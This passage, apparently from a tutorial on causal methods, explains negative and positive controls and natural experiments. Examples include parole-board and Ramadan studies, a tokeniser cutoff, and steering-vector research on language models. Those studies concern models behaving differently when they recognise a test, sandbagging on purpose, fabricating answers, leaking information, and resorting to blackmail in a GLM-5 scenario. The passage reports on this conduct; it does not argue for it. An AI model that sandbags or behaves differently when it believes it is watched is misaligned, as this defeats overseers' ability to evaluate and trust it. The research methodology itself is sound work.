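| Filling in a short form | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Using a blue pen instead of a black one | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The long form shows the whole bias, because bad sleep affects it exactly as much as it affects climbing. The short form shows that there is a bias, but subtracting 0.25 would remove only half of it. Choice of pen would falsely suggest there is no bias, because sleep doesn't affect it. Reluctance to use a stepladder would also be a poor control, because fear might really affect it, so a correlation there wouldn't indicate bias.

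### Fathers who smoke

Children whose mothers smoked during pregnancy have more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on average. One explanation is that chemicals from the smoke reach the fetus and affect its brain. In this explanation, the mother's smoking is the cause and exposure in the womb is the mediator. However, people with attention problems are more likely to smoke, and they may pass on genes that contribute to those problems. Smoking is also more common in poorer households.

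Langley, Heron and colleagues (2012) used fathers' smoking as a negative control exposure in *Maternal and Paternal Smoking During Pregnancy and Risk of ADHD Symptoms in Offspring*, which drew on a long-running study of families in and around Bristol. A father shares the household and passes on genes, but his smoking exposes the fetus far less than the mother's does. Fathers' smoking during the pregnancy was associated with children's symptoms about as strongly as mothers' smoking was, and the association remained when the mother did not smoke. The researchers concluded that genes or the household may explain the association with mothers' smoking better than an effect in the womb does.

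The strength of this conclusion depends on whether the two biases are equal. Suppose that, compared with children of non-smokers, children score 3 points higher on a symptom scale if their mothers smoked and 2 points higher if only their fathers did. If genes and household circumstances add 2 points in both cases, exposure in the womb accounts for the remaining point. If they are 50% more strongly linked to mothers' smoking than to fathers', they add 3 points when mothers smoked, and exposure in the womb accounts for nothing. Passive smoking could instead make the estimated effect too small. If some of the 2 points linked to fathers' smoking came from smoke that the mother breathed in, subtracting all of them would remove part of the effect under study.

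Birth weight serves as a positive control for this design. Smoking in pregnancy is a well-established cause of low birth weight, and mothers' smoking is much more strongly associated with it than fathers' smoking is. Comparing parents can therefore reveal a large effect in the womb, but a small effect on attention could still fall within the margin of error for the difference between the parents.

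### A salmon in a brain scanner

Negative controls can also expose faulty statistics. A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal while the person does a task. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling.

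The researchers tested 8,064 voxels and counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 tests. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them clustered in the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, chance would produce about eight false positives on average, and these tend to clump because neighbouring voxels share noise. When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed.

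The salmon scan used the same scanner, software and number of tests as a scan of a living participant, so it can reveal errors from those sources. It can't reveal errors caused by breathing or head movements, because the salmon was dead. It also doesn't show that any particular finding in living people is false.

The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. If a researcher tested each of QwQ-32B's 1.8 million neurons for a response to evaluation prompts, using the salmon study's threshold of p < 0.001, they would expect about 1,800 to pass even if none responded.

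### Controls for interventions on a network

When a researcher subtracts an evaluation vector and refusals fall, the drop could have several causes unrelated to evaluation. Each type of control tests for a different one.

| Control | What it shares with the original test | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Size of the push, layer and tokens | Any push of this size changes the behaviour |
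| Vector from shuffled labels | Size, example texts and method of extraction | Any vector made from these texts changes the behaviour |
| Random direction matched for disruption | Amount of change in the model's other predictions | Anything this disruptive changes the behaviour |
| Vector from unrelated sentences | Size, method, and being a difference between real texts | Any meaningful contrast changes the behaviour |
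| Random neurons | Number of neurons and their layers | Interfering with this many neurons changes the behaviour |
| Untrained network | Architecture and method of analysis | The method gives this result for any network |

To shuffle the labels, the researcher tosses a coin for each of her pairs of prompts about testing and deployment. If it lands heads, she subtracts the testing activations from the deployment activations instead of the other way round. She then averages the differences as before. The texts and the procedure are the same, but the average no longer consistently points from deployment to testing.

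Feng and colleagues compared their selected neurons with random ones, matching them for number and layer but not for activity. If many of the random neurons are almost always near zero, fixing them changes little, and the control is too weak. A stricter control would draw random neurons whose activations vary about as much as those of the selected ones.

Untrained networks are most useful as controls for probes and other methods of reading information from a network. Random weights preserve much of the information in a prompt, so a probe on an untrained network might pick out evaluation prompts just because they contain the word "test". If the probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its success is not evidence of anything the model learned. Untrained networks can't serve as controls for a fall in refusals, because they write gibberish and never refuse.

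### Three controls compared

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared three of these controls in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors targeted seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for the model's own survival. Each test question offered two answers, and the gain was how much steering raised the probability of the answer it was meant to favour.

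Raj chose the layer and strength of each vector on separate data, then kept them fixed. This left 109 interventions, which raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 10.5 to 14.4). He tested each against 20 control vectors of each type. To match for disruption, he measured how much the real vector changed the model's next-word predictions on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. He then scaled each random vector until it changed those predictions by within 10% of the same amount, which was possible in 94.7% of attempts.

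The last column of the table combines his results for the four models. It shows the number of interventions whose gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their own controls.

| Control | Average gain from control vectors | Interventions that clearly beat their controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.1 points | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Random, matched for disruption | 0.3 points | 92 of 109 (84%) |
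| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 79 of 109 (72%) |

The averages near zero are only weak evidence that the random vectors had little effect. Random vectors push the answer up about as often as down, so their average would be close to zero even if each one changed the model's behaviour a lot. The last column is more informative because it accounts for how widely the controls vary. With only 20 controls, however, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest value among them, and Raj treats the comparison as descriptive.

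Shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where only 17 of 32 interventions clearly did so. This may be because shuffling does not remove the original direction. Suppose each pair's difference is the sum of a part shared by all pairs, with length 1, and a part unique to that pair, with length 2. After shuffling, both parts mostly cancel, but their relative sizes stay the same however many pairs there are. The researcher then rescales the result to length 1. A typical shuffled vector will therefore have a component of about 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45, along the shared direction, pointing forwards or backwards at random. The controls that point forwards are weaker versions of the vector under test.

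Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, but notes that this doesn't show that a direction is the model's only representation of a behaviour. None of the three controls can detect whether a vector combines more than one thing, such as recognition and caution.

A steering vector can also encode the labels on the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracted the effects of five random vectors of equal length and found an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels, but zero with the labels reversed. A vector that acted only on the meaning of the answers should have kept its effect. The effect was large in two other answer formats, so the labels may not fully explain it. Still, comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed that the effect depended on the labels.

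Negative control outcomes can reveal side effects that control vectors miss. Raj chose steering strengths that did little damage to performance on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured accuracy on school-level maths problems, which had not been used to choose the strengths. Steering towards or away from behaviours such as sycophancy should not affect arithmetic, yet accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual falls were statistically clear, so it is uncertain how much any one model was damaged.

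### When random directions have effects

Steering a model along a random direction sometimes has no effect. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered the model Gemma-2-9B towards using analogies. The learned vector raised one rating of the answers from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of equal length left it at 3.22.

In other experiments, random directions have clear effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used one random direction as a control for a vector meant to change how often a model's outputs fell into a category called "social". At one strength, the random direction lowered the rate by 6.58 points. Compared with this control, pushing one way along the real vector raised the rate by 23.70 points and pushing the other way lowered it by 17.78. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +17 and −24 points. The comparison with the control gives the better estimate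 if any push lowers the rate by 6.58 points, and the comparison with no steering is better if this particular random vector happened to do so. Testing one random vector isn't enough to tell which is true, and the paper calls it a limited control.

Testing several random vectors shows how much their effects vary. In *GEMS* (2026), learned steering vectors made a chosen group of words more likely on about 77% of prompts on average. Vectors from three random seeds averaged 48%, but individual results ranged from 10% to 76%, so a single random vector could have seemed about as effective as the learned ones.

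The variation also grows with the strength of steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tried to suppress a model's fabrications with four vectors made from instructed or spontaneous deception. Without steering, the fabrication measure was 6.2.

| Vector | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception, from the prompt | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
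| Instructed deception, from the response | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the prompt | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the response | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Range of six random vectors | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

At the lowest strength, all four vectors reduced fabrication more than any random vector did. At the highest strength, three of the four were within the random range, and the fourth made fabrication far more common. A researcher who tested only the highest strength, expecting the clearest result, would have missed the reduction.

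A random direction can also have little effect on one outcome and a large effect on another. The post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector built from the difference between telling a model that a script would grade its answer and telling it that a human would. A commenter compared a similar vector with one random vector of equal length. The random vector moved ratings of the model's personality by no more than 5 points on any trait shown. But in a scenario where the model could leak information, it leaked in 94% of cases when the commenter subtracted the random vector and 48% when they added it. For the grading vector, the figures were 34% and 92%. The commenter described the work as rushed and tested only one random vector, but the 46-point difference it produced suggests that arbitrary changes can easily shift a model's behaviour in either direction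 in some safety scenarios.

### The book on the shelf

Anthropic reported that random control vectors had substantially smaller effects than its main vector in steering experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. This makes it unlikely that the main vector's effect came from its size alone, but it is little evidence about the effects of vectors in other meaningful directions.

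In 2026, a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model. They applied the vectors at all layers at once in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. They made one control vector from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, reports that this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one meant to suppress evaluation awareness.

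The book vector also had opposite effects in its two directions. When the team steered towards the bottom shelf, the model typically resorted to blackmail. When they steered towards the top shelf, it often wrote that it was being evaluated and did not blackmail anyone. General damage to the model would not easily explain this, because the effects of damage should not depend so neatly on the direction of steering. The team also checked whether steering had badly impaired the model's performance in mathematics and in using software tools.

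Geometry can explain why a vector made from sentences about a book on a shelf might have more influence than a random vector of the same length. The residual stream in three of Raj's models has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only 1/√4,096, or about 1.6%, of its length along any one direction that affects blackmail. But suppose that activations on ordinary text vary mainly along 100 directions, including that one. The difference between the activations for two real sentences will then lie mostly within those 100 directions, and will typically have 1/√100, or 10%, of its length along the direction that affects blackmail, more than six times the random vector's share. Any association the model has learned between shelves and tests would add to the sentence vector's influence.

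A researcher can't avoid the problem by picking a control vector at right angles to the one she is testing. Raj steered each of his seven behaviours and measured the other six, which gave 1,176 measurements across models and depths. The probability of the other behaviours changed by about 3.6 points on average at the most sensitive depth, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points elsewhere. The size of these changes was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with how closely the two vectors were aligned, whether in the same or opposite directions.

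The result on GLM-5 has two possible explanations. The book vector and the awareness vector may both affect blackmail by routes unrelated to recognising a test, in which case the remarks are by-products. Or the book vector may affect whether the model recognises a test, which then changes its behaviour. The second explanation is plausible because the remarks appeared when the team steered towards the top shelf. If it is right, the book vector was not a valid negative control, because it shared the claimed mechanism, and the result is not evidence against evaluation awareness as a cause.

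On either reading, the meaning of the sentences used to build a vector is a poor guide to what the vector does. Smith reports other results that support this. Some effects reversed as steering became stronger, and a vector could reduce both remarks about evaluation and misbehaviour in the answers without such remarks. If awareness of evaluation were the only thing restraining the model, suppressing it should make misbehaviour more common.

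The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences in how models behave when they recognise a test and when they don't. But it wants more evidence before developers base safety claims on steering. In preliminary tests, vectors that changed the model's beliefs about an evaluation's purpose worked at least as well as vectors that suppressed its awareness of being evaluated.

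A researcher could improve this control by using many unrelated contrasts instead of one. Suppose she compares an awareness vector with 19 vectors made from sentences about books, weather or furniture. If the awareness vector were just another contrast of the same kind, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. She should also measure recognition under each control and exclude any that change it.

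### A null result and its positive controls

Controls are just as important when an intervention seems to do nothing. An independent researcher tested whether evaluation awareness causes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. He prompted the model to sandbag and built a direction from the difference between evaluation and deployment prompts. He used each question in both a benchmark format and a natural one so that the direction would not simply represent the format.

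Before examining the results, he fixed the criteria for a causal effect. Steering from one extreme to the other had to raise or lower accuracy as predicted, by at least 5 percentage points and by more than steering along 24 random directions of equal length (p < 0.05). His rule for choosing the main layer, also fixed in advance, selected layer 12 because its direction worked well on new wordings. Layer 24 had separated the original prompts almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance) but scored only 0.635 on new wordings, where random directions and simple features such as prompt length did about as well.

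At layer 12, accuracy on 300 multiple-choice questions changed by −1.77 points over the whole range of steering. About a fifth of random directions would be expected to change it as much (p = 0.20), so the result met neither criterion. At layer 24, steering changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the change was in the wrong direction and no larger than random steering produced. Without the comparison with random directions, it might have been mistaken for a discovery.

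The steering was very weak, however. The researcher measured its effect on the model's predictions for harmless prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and was about 0.001 at the strongest setting. A standard inequality implies that, at this divergence, no answer's probability can change by more than √(0.001/2), or about 2.2 percentage points. If steering affected predictions on the test questions no more than on the harmless prompts, going from one extreme setting to the other could shift an answer's probability by at most about 4.5 points. Accuracy could change more than this only if many answers were close to a tie. The experiment therefore had little chance of meeting its 5-point criterion, and the researcher limits his conclusion to the strengths he tested.

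For the same reason, the model's unchanged accuracy on unrelated questions after steering is not very informative. He took it as a sign that the intervention was selective, but an intervention too weak to affect anything would give the same result.

A positive control revealed a different error in the study. The model should answer many questions correctly when it is not sandbagging, but in an early check it scored zero both with and without sandbagging. The scoring program was comparing letters, such as "A", with numbers, such as 0, so it marked every answer wrong. If the error had gone unnoticed, accuracy would have been zero at every steering strength, which would have looked like strong evidence that awareness has no effect.

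This check tested the scoring but not the steering. A positive control for the steering would use a direction already known to change the model's accuracy, applied at the same layer and with the same divergence on harmless prompts. If that direction also had no effect, the steering was too weak to test the evaluation direction. If it changed accuracy substantially and the evaluation direction did not, the null result would be much stronger evidence that the evaluation direction doesn't cause sandbagging in the model.

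## Natural experiments

Negative controls can reveal confounding but don't remove it. Sometimes an event that no researcher arranged removes much of it. For example, a faulty transmitter might prevent half of a town from hearing a radio report about a ladder accident. Who missed the report wouldn't depend on how badly people slept or how they felt about ladders, so the two halves should differ only in whether they heard it. Researchers call such variation *as-if random*. This is weaker than real randomisation, because the half without a signal may happen to be poorer or older.

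An *instrumental variable* is a source of variation, such as the fault, that changes the variable under study and affects the outcome only through that variable. Researchers estimate the variable's effect by dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the variable. A *regression discontinuity* design compares cases just either side of a cutoff that determines how they are treated. If a firm trains only the workers it hired after 1 March, researchers can use those hired in late February to estimate how the early March recruits would have behaved without training. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. If refusals to climb rise from 20% to 35% in one town after the report, and from 20% to 25% in a town without it, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. This estimate is correct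 only if refusals would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the report.

### From an outside event to an internal cause

By itself, a natural experiment usually identifies the effect of an outside event, such as the report. Claiming that fear caused the behaviour also requires the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the event affected behaviour only through fear.

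Suppose the report raises listeners' fear by 0.5 and their reluctance to climb by 0.1. If it affects reluctance only by frightening them, each unit of fear raises reluctance by 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. But the report may also have mentioned that a common make of ladder has weak rungs, which would deter even someone who felt no fear. If that information accounts for 0.06 of the 0.1, only 0.04 comes through fear. Each unit of fear then raises reluctance by only 0.04 / 0.5, or 0.08, so the first estimate was 2.5 times the true effect.

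The error equals the event's effect through the other path divided by its effect on fear, here 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12. If the report had raised fear by only 0.1, the same 0.06 would have produced an error of 0.6. An event that barely changes the internal state is therefore a poor instrument, even when its other effects are small.

Mediation analysis and instrumental variables rely on different assumptions. Bad sleep biased the regressions in the earlier confounding example, but it does not bias an instrumental-variable estimate, because the transmitter fault is unrelated to sleep. A direct effect of the report does bias that estimate, whereas mediation analysis allows for such an effect. The table applies both methods to three versions of the confounding example, with the report in place of the notice.

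| What determines reluctance, apart from chance | True effect of one unit of fear | Estimate from regression | Estimate from instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × fear + bad sleep | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.08 × fear + 0.06 × report + bad sleep | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 × report + bad sleep | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The instrumental-variable estimate is exactly right in the first row. In the last row, where fear has no effect, it is further from the truth than the regression estimate. A researcher who measured only the report, fear and reluctance could not tell from the instrumental-variable estimate whether the first or second row described her case.

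The estimate also applies only to the people whose fear the event changes. In an earlier example, the notice frightened one half of the population, but fear would have deterred only the other half. An event that frightened the same half and had no direct effect on reluctance would give an estimate of zero, even though a unit of fear raises reluctance by 0.4 on average across the whole population.

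### Parole decisions between meals

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of Israeli parole boards, became famous as evidence that hungry or tired judges are harsh. The study covered 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Most were on requests for parole, and the rest were on other requests, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge decided 14–35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which divided the day into three sessions.

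The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often in the first three cases of a session than in the last three.

Danziger and colleagues attributed the decline to mental depletion. They proposed that repeated decisions use up a limited mental resource, so a depleted judge takes the easier option and leaves the prisoner's situation as it was. Refusing did seem easier, as it took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for granting a request, and the written decision was about half as long. When the researchers used both the number of cases already decided and the minutes already spent to predict the rulings, only the number of cases mattered. This suggested that deciding was more tiring than the passage of time. But the two predictors were closely correlated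 (0.72), so the data could not separate their effects well.

In this study, the outside cause is a case's position between breaks, the outcome is the ruling, and depletion is the proposed mediator. The study shows that position affects rulings if the order of cases was as-if random, but it can't show that depletion mediates the effect. Danziger and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the judges' mental resources or mood, and that they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest because the judges ate in every break. They could estimate the effect of position on rulings (the 0.1 in the radio example) but not its effect on depletion (the 0.5), so they could not have calculated an effect per unit of depletion even if the exclusion restriction held.

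### Was the order of cases random?

Danziger and colleagues gave several reasons to think so. The judge chose when to stop, but did not know the details of the next case. The order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings or learn when the judge had eaten. The people involved also did not seem to know of the pattern. When the researchers later showed 16 board members three possible patterns, 15 chose the one in which a case's position made no difference, and none chose the one found in the data.

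The researchers also compared characteristics of the cases, such as what the prisoner had done years earlier. A judge's fatigue can't change these characteristics, so they work as negative control outcomes.

| Characteristic | First three cases of a session | Last three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation programme in place | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Average months served | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Average previous imprisonments | 1.91 | 1.95 |
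| Average severity of crime, from 1 to 7 | 2.92 | 2.77 |

Only the difference in severity was statistically significant, and it should have made the early rulings harsher, not more lenient.

This check covers only the characteristics the researchers measured. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions, told reporters that he found the result too neat to be plausible. According to Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), he suspected that the judges had put the cases in some order without the researchers realising. Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

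Later that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) reviews their objections. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. They usually left prisoners without a lawyer until the end of a session, and those prisoners were less likely to succeed. A lawyer with several clients could also choose their order, and might have begun with the strongest case.

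The original comparison of cases did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Lawyers' arrival times also can't explain when the boards heard prisoners without lawyers, so something else must have determined that.

For example, suppose a board grants 50% of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 15% from those without, at any time of day. If 95% of prisoners at the start of a session have lawyers and only 20% at the end do, the approval rate falls from 48% to 22%, even though a case's position in the session has no effect on the ruling. This difference in representation could bring the rate close to zero only if prisoners without lawyers almost never succeeded.

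In their reply, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to their regressions and reported that the downward trend remained. They also denied that cases were ordered by prison. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive because the researchers had information on the prisons for only five of the 50 days and did not say how much the effect shrank after they accounted for lawyers. The amount matters because a trend can lose most of its size and still be statistically significant.

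### A judge who never tires

Even a random order of cases might not have been enough to show that hunger or tiredness affected the rulings. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) simulates a judge who makes no errors and never becomes tired or hungry. She hears 10,000 cases in random order. As in the real data, she grants 36% of requests, and granting a request takes longer than refusing one. Each session is limited to 60 minutes. If the next case would take her past the limit, she hears it first after the break.

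The rate of favourable rulings also fell steeply within each simulated session, because the simulated judge postpones cases too long for the time left, and the cases she would grant tend to be longer. When five minutes remain, 46% of the cases she would refuse are short enough to fit, but only 12% of the cases she would grant. She would refuse 64% of all cases and grant 36%, so about 29% of all cases are refusals that fit (0.64 × 46%) and about 4% are grants that fit (0.36 × 12%). Grants therefore make up about 13% of the cases she can still hear, instead of 36%. The cases she postpones are more often grants, and they raise the rate at the start of the next session.

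This explanation works only if the judge or her staff can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues had said that judges did not know the details in advance, so Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has taken her past the limit. When all her cases were included, her rulings showed no decline.

The graph in the original study, however, left out the last 5% of the data from each session, to avoid points based on very few cases. Long cases are more likely to run past the limit and more likely to be grants, so leaving out the final cases removes a disproportionate number of grants. When Glöckner did the same to his simulated data and also let successive rulings resemble each other slightly, the grant rate fell by roughly 15 percentage points within a session, even without foresight.

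Glöckner claims to explain only part of the pattern. His simulated sessions began with a rate of about 45%, not the observed 65%. His account also does not easily explain the high rate at the start of the day, because judges are unlikely to postpone a case until another day. He estimates that scheduling could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points. Prisoners without lawyers, fatigue or both might explain the rest. Other researchers can't check this by reanalysing the rulings, because the data's providers did not allow Danziger and colleagues to share it.

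The size of the decline is another reason to doubt that depletion explains all of it. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised effect of 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested depletion with 2,142 participants, the average effect was 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. Hours of real decisions may be more tiring than a laboratory task, but their effect would have to be almost 50 times as large. Chatziathanasiou quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who wrote that if hunger affected people this strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". This argument doesn't rule out a small effect of fatigue, or an effect of position through some other mechanism.

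### Judges who fast

Mehmood and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more lenient when fasting during Ramadan, the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsh. The daily fast lasts from dawn to sunset, so its length depends on latitude and season, and Ramadan moves through the seasons from year to year. Researchers can therefore compare long fasts with short ones without relying on the order in which a court hears its cases.

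Comparing the two findings partly tests the exclusion restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting for lunch raises hunger by 1 unit and lowers the rate of favourable rulings by 10 percentage points, while a day's fast raises hunger by 2 units and raises the rate by 10 points. Using the wait as an instrument for hunger gives an effect of −10 points per unit, while using the fast gives +5. Hunger could have both effects only if it worked in opposite directions in the two groups of judges. Otherwise, at least one event affects rulings by another path, or at least one comparison is confounded.

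Ramadan could also affect rulings in ways other than hunger. Religious observance may encourage mercy, and people who fast also change when they sleep, eat and work. The result is therefore poor evidence that hunger makes judges lenient. It counts against the popular belief that hunger makes judges harsher, but is less relevant to mental depletion, which Danziger and colleagues linked to the number of decisions a judge had made.

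### The cutoff in a tokeniser's vocabulary

Natural experiments also occur in language model training. Before training, developers build a *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text and joins them into a new token. Developers choose the number of steps in advance, such as 32,000. If "hello" becomes a token within those steps, the model always receives it as one unit; otherwise, it may receive "he" followed by "llo".

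In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated how including a string such as "hello" in a tokeniser's vocabulary affects the probability that a trained model gives to the string's characters. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares strings just either side of the vocabulary cutoff. Comparing all the strings that became tokens with all those that did not would be misleading, because the former are generally more common. But there is little reason for the 31,990th string to differ much from the 32,010th, except that only the first is in the vocabulary.

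They continued the joining process past the cutoff to find out which strings would have come next. For each string near the cutoff, they averaged the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its characters, over the contexts where it appeared in a validation text. They then fitted the equation

Average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × (1 if the string is a token, 0 if not)

Here f is a smooth function, usually a straight line, that describes how log-probability changes with rank. The jump at the cutoff, ψ, is the estimated effect of being a token. The equation includes f because strings differ in rank even within a narrow window. Suppose log-probability fell by 0.2 for every 1,000 ranks and being a token had no effect. The 2,000 strings before the cutoff would still average 0.4 higher than the 2,000 after it, because their average ranks are 2,000 apart. In the equation, f would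 account for that difference, and ψ would be zero.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the log-probability was −7.72 for tokens at the cutoff and −10.60 for strings just outside it. The difference is 2.88 *nats* (natural-log units), so being a token made the characters about 18 times as probable (e^2.88). In models with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

The design assumes that, without the cutoff, the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank, with no jump at that point. This continuity assumption is plausible because developers choose the cutoff before they train the model, usually as a round number. The estimate was unstable with windows of fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. More flexible curves gave similar results.

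The result also describes only strings near the 32,000th place, not the most common words. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, where strings at the cutoff are more common, and similar with 128,000 to what it was with 32,000. Lesci and colleagues think their estimate may hold somewhat beyond the window, because log-probability hardly changed with rank apart from the jump. Most of their models were small, and all were trained on English.

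The study identifies a cause in the model's training, not an internal state. The model may predict "hello" better because it has learned a separate internal representation of the whole word, but joining the characters into one token also changes how many predictions it must make. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability predicts a single token with probability 1/32,000 and a particular pair of tokens with probability 1/32,000², a difference of about 10.4 nats before any learning. The number of predictions need not matter after training, since a perfect model would give the characters the same probability either way. But real models are imperfect, so a researcher can't assume that the jump in a trained model comes only from a learned representation.

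The way the effect changed during training is also hard to attribute to a single mechanism. In the 57-million-parameter model, it fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew again, even though the model's predictions were improving.

### Comparing stages of training

Developers sometimes release *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. It is difficult to treat differences between checkpoints as a natural experiment. Feng and colleagues' comparison of three checkpoints from the OLMo 3 family illustrates the difficulty, although they did not claim that it was a natural experiment.

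The developers trained OLMo 3 first to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and finally with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. On two sets of harmful requests, the models' remarks about being tested were about as common after the second stage as after the first, but substantially more common after RLVR. Feng and colleagues found the neurons behind such remarks in each checkpoint as they had in QwQ-32B. After RLVR, more neurons had activations that differed by over one standard deviation between the remarks and the rest of the reasoning.

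Fixing 5,000 of these neurons nearly eliminated the remarks in every checkpoint, so the neurons help to produce them. But changes in the neurons did not necessarily cause the increase. RLVR can also change how a model reasons, how much it writes and how bluntly it states a suspicion. If the remarks only became blunter, the same neurons might distinguish them more sharply. Feng and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that RLVR increased the remarks directly through these neurons. They suggest that a model may learn to anticipate what an evaluator will reward, with evaluation awareness as a by-product, but they did not test this.

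Three checkpoints are also very few. Two unrelated quantities that each changed at random would give the same ordering of three checkpoints one time in six.

A second branch of training would help to isolate the effect of the rewards. Suppose somebody trained a copy of the checkpoint from before RLVR for just as long on more example answers. If remarks rose from 13% to 40% with RLVR and from 13% to 20% in the copy, using RLVR instead of more examples would explain 20 points of the 27-point rise.

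Testing whether the neurons carry that effect would require another intervention. Neurons keep their positions between checkpoints, so a researcher could run the RLVR model with the selected neurons set to their values from the earlier checkpoint on the same text. If the remarks fell to their earlier rate, the change in those neurons would be necessary for the increase. This is activation patching with a training stage as the cause, so it has the usual risk of creating unnatural mixtures of activations.

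Comparing checkpoints cannot show whether awareness causes refusal, either. Even if RLVR raised both, dividing the change in refusal by the change in awareness, as in the radio example, would be very hard to justify. RLVR could affect refusal in many ways that don't involve recognising a test, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

### Random seeds and training errors

Training a model twice on the same data with different random seeds can produce two different networks. A *random seed* is a number that determines a program's arbitrary choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Because the seed is random, differences between such networks might look like an ideal natural experiment.

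Comparing models trained with different random seeds doesn't isolate the effect of one internal trait, because a seed can alter thousands of things at once. Suppose a researcher trains 20 models with different seeds and finds that those with more evaluation awareness refuse more often. The prompts and data were the same for every model, so they can't explain the correlation. But some seeds may have produced models that are more cautious in general, and caution could increase both refusals and suspicion of tests. Assigning seeds at random therefore doesn't make awareness independent of caution.

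Seeds are more useful for judging whether a difference between two models is larger than chance would produce. Suppose five models trained in the same way refuse 50%, 54%, 57%, 59% and 60% of harmful requests, an average of 56% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A model trained in a new way refuses 62%. That is higher than any of the five, but the standard error for comparing one new model with the average of five is about 4.5 points, so the 6-point gap could easily be due to the seed. Asking the new model more questions would not resolve this, because it would still be a single training run.

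For this purpose, the seeds must vary the training. The seeds Feng and colleagues used varied only the random choice of tokens when their models generated answers. Differences between those runs show how much one trained network's answers vary, not how much a network trained with another seed might differ.

An error during training could also create a useful comparison. For example, a fault might delete a random half of the documents about a set of obscure battles, each of which appears in only one document. If the model then correctly answered 60% of questions about battles whose documents remained and 20% of questions about the others, having the document in training raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The comparison works within a single model because each battle is a separate case with its own outcome, like each string in the tokeniser study.

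If the fault instead deleted half of the documents about safety tests, the researcher could not make such a comparison. The model could still learn to recognise tests in general from the remaining documents, and that ability could affect its answers to every prompt. The researcher would need another model trained without the fault. Two successive releases from the same developer would rarely be suitable, because developers usually change much more than one set of documents between releases.

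### When to train models on purpose

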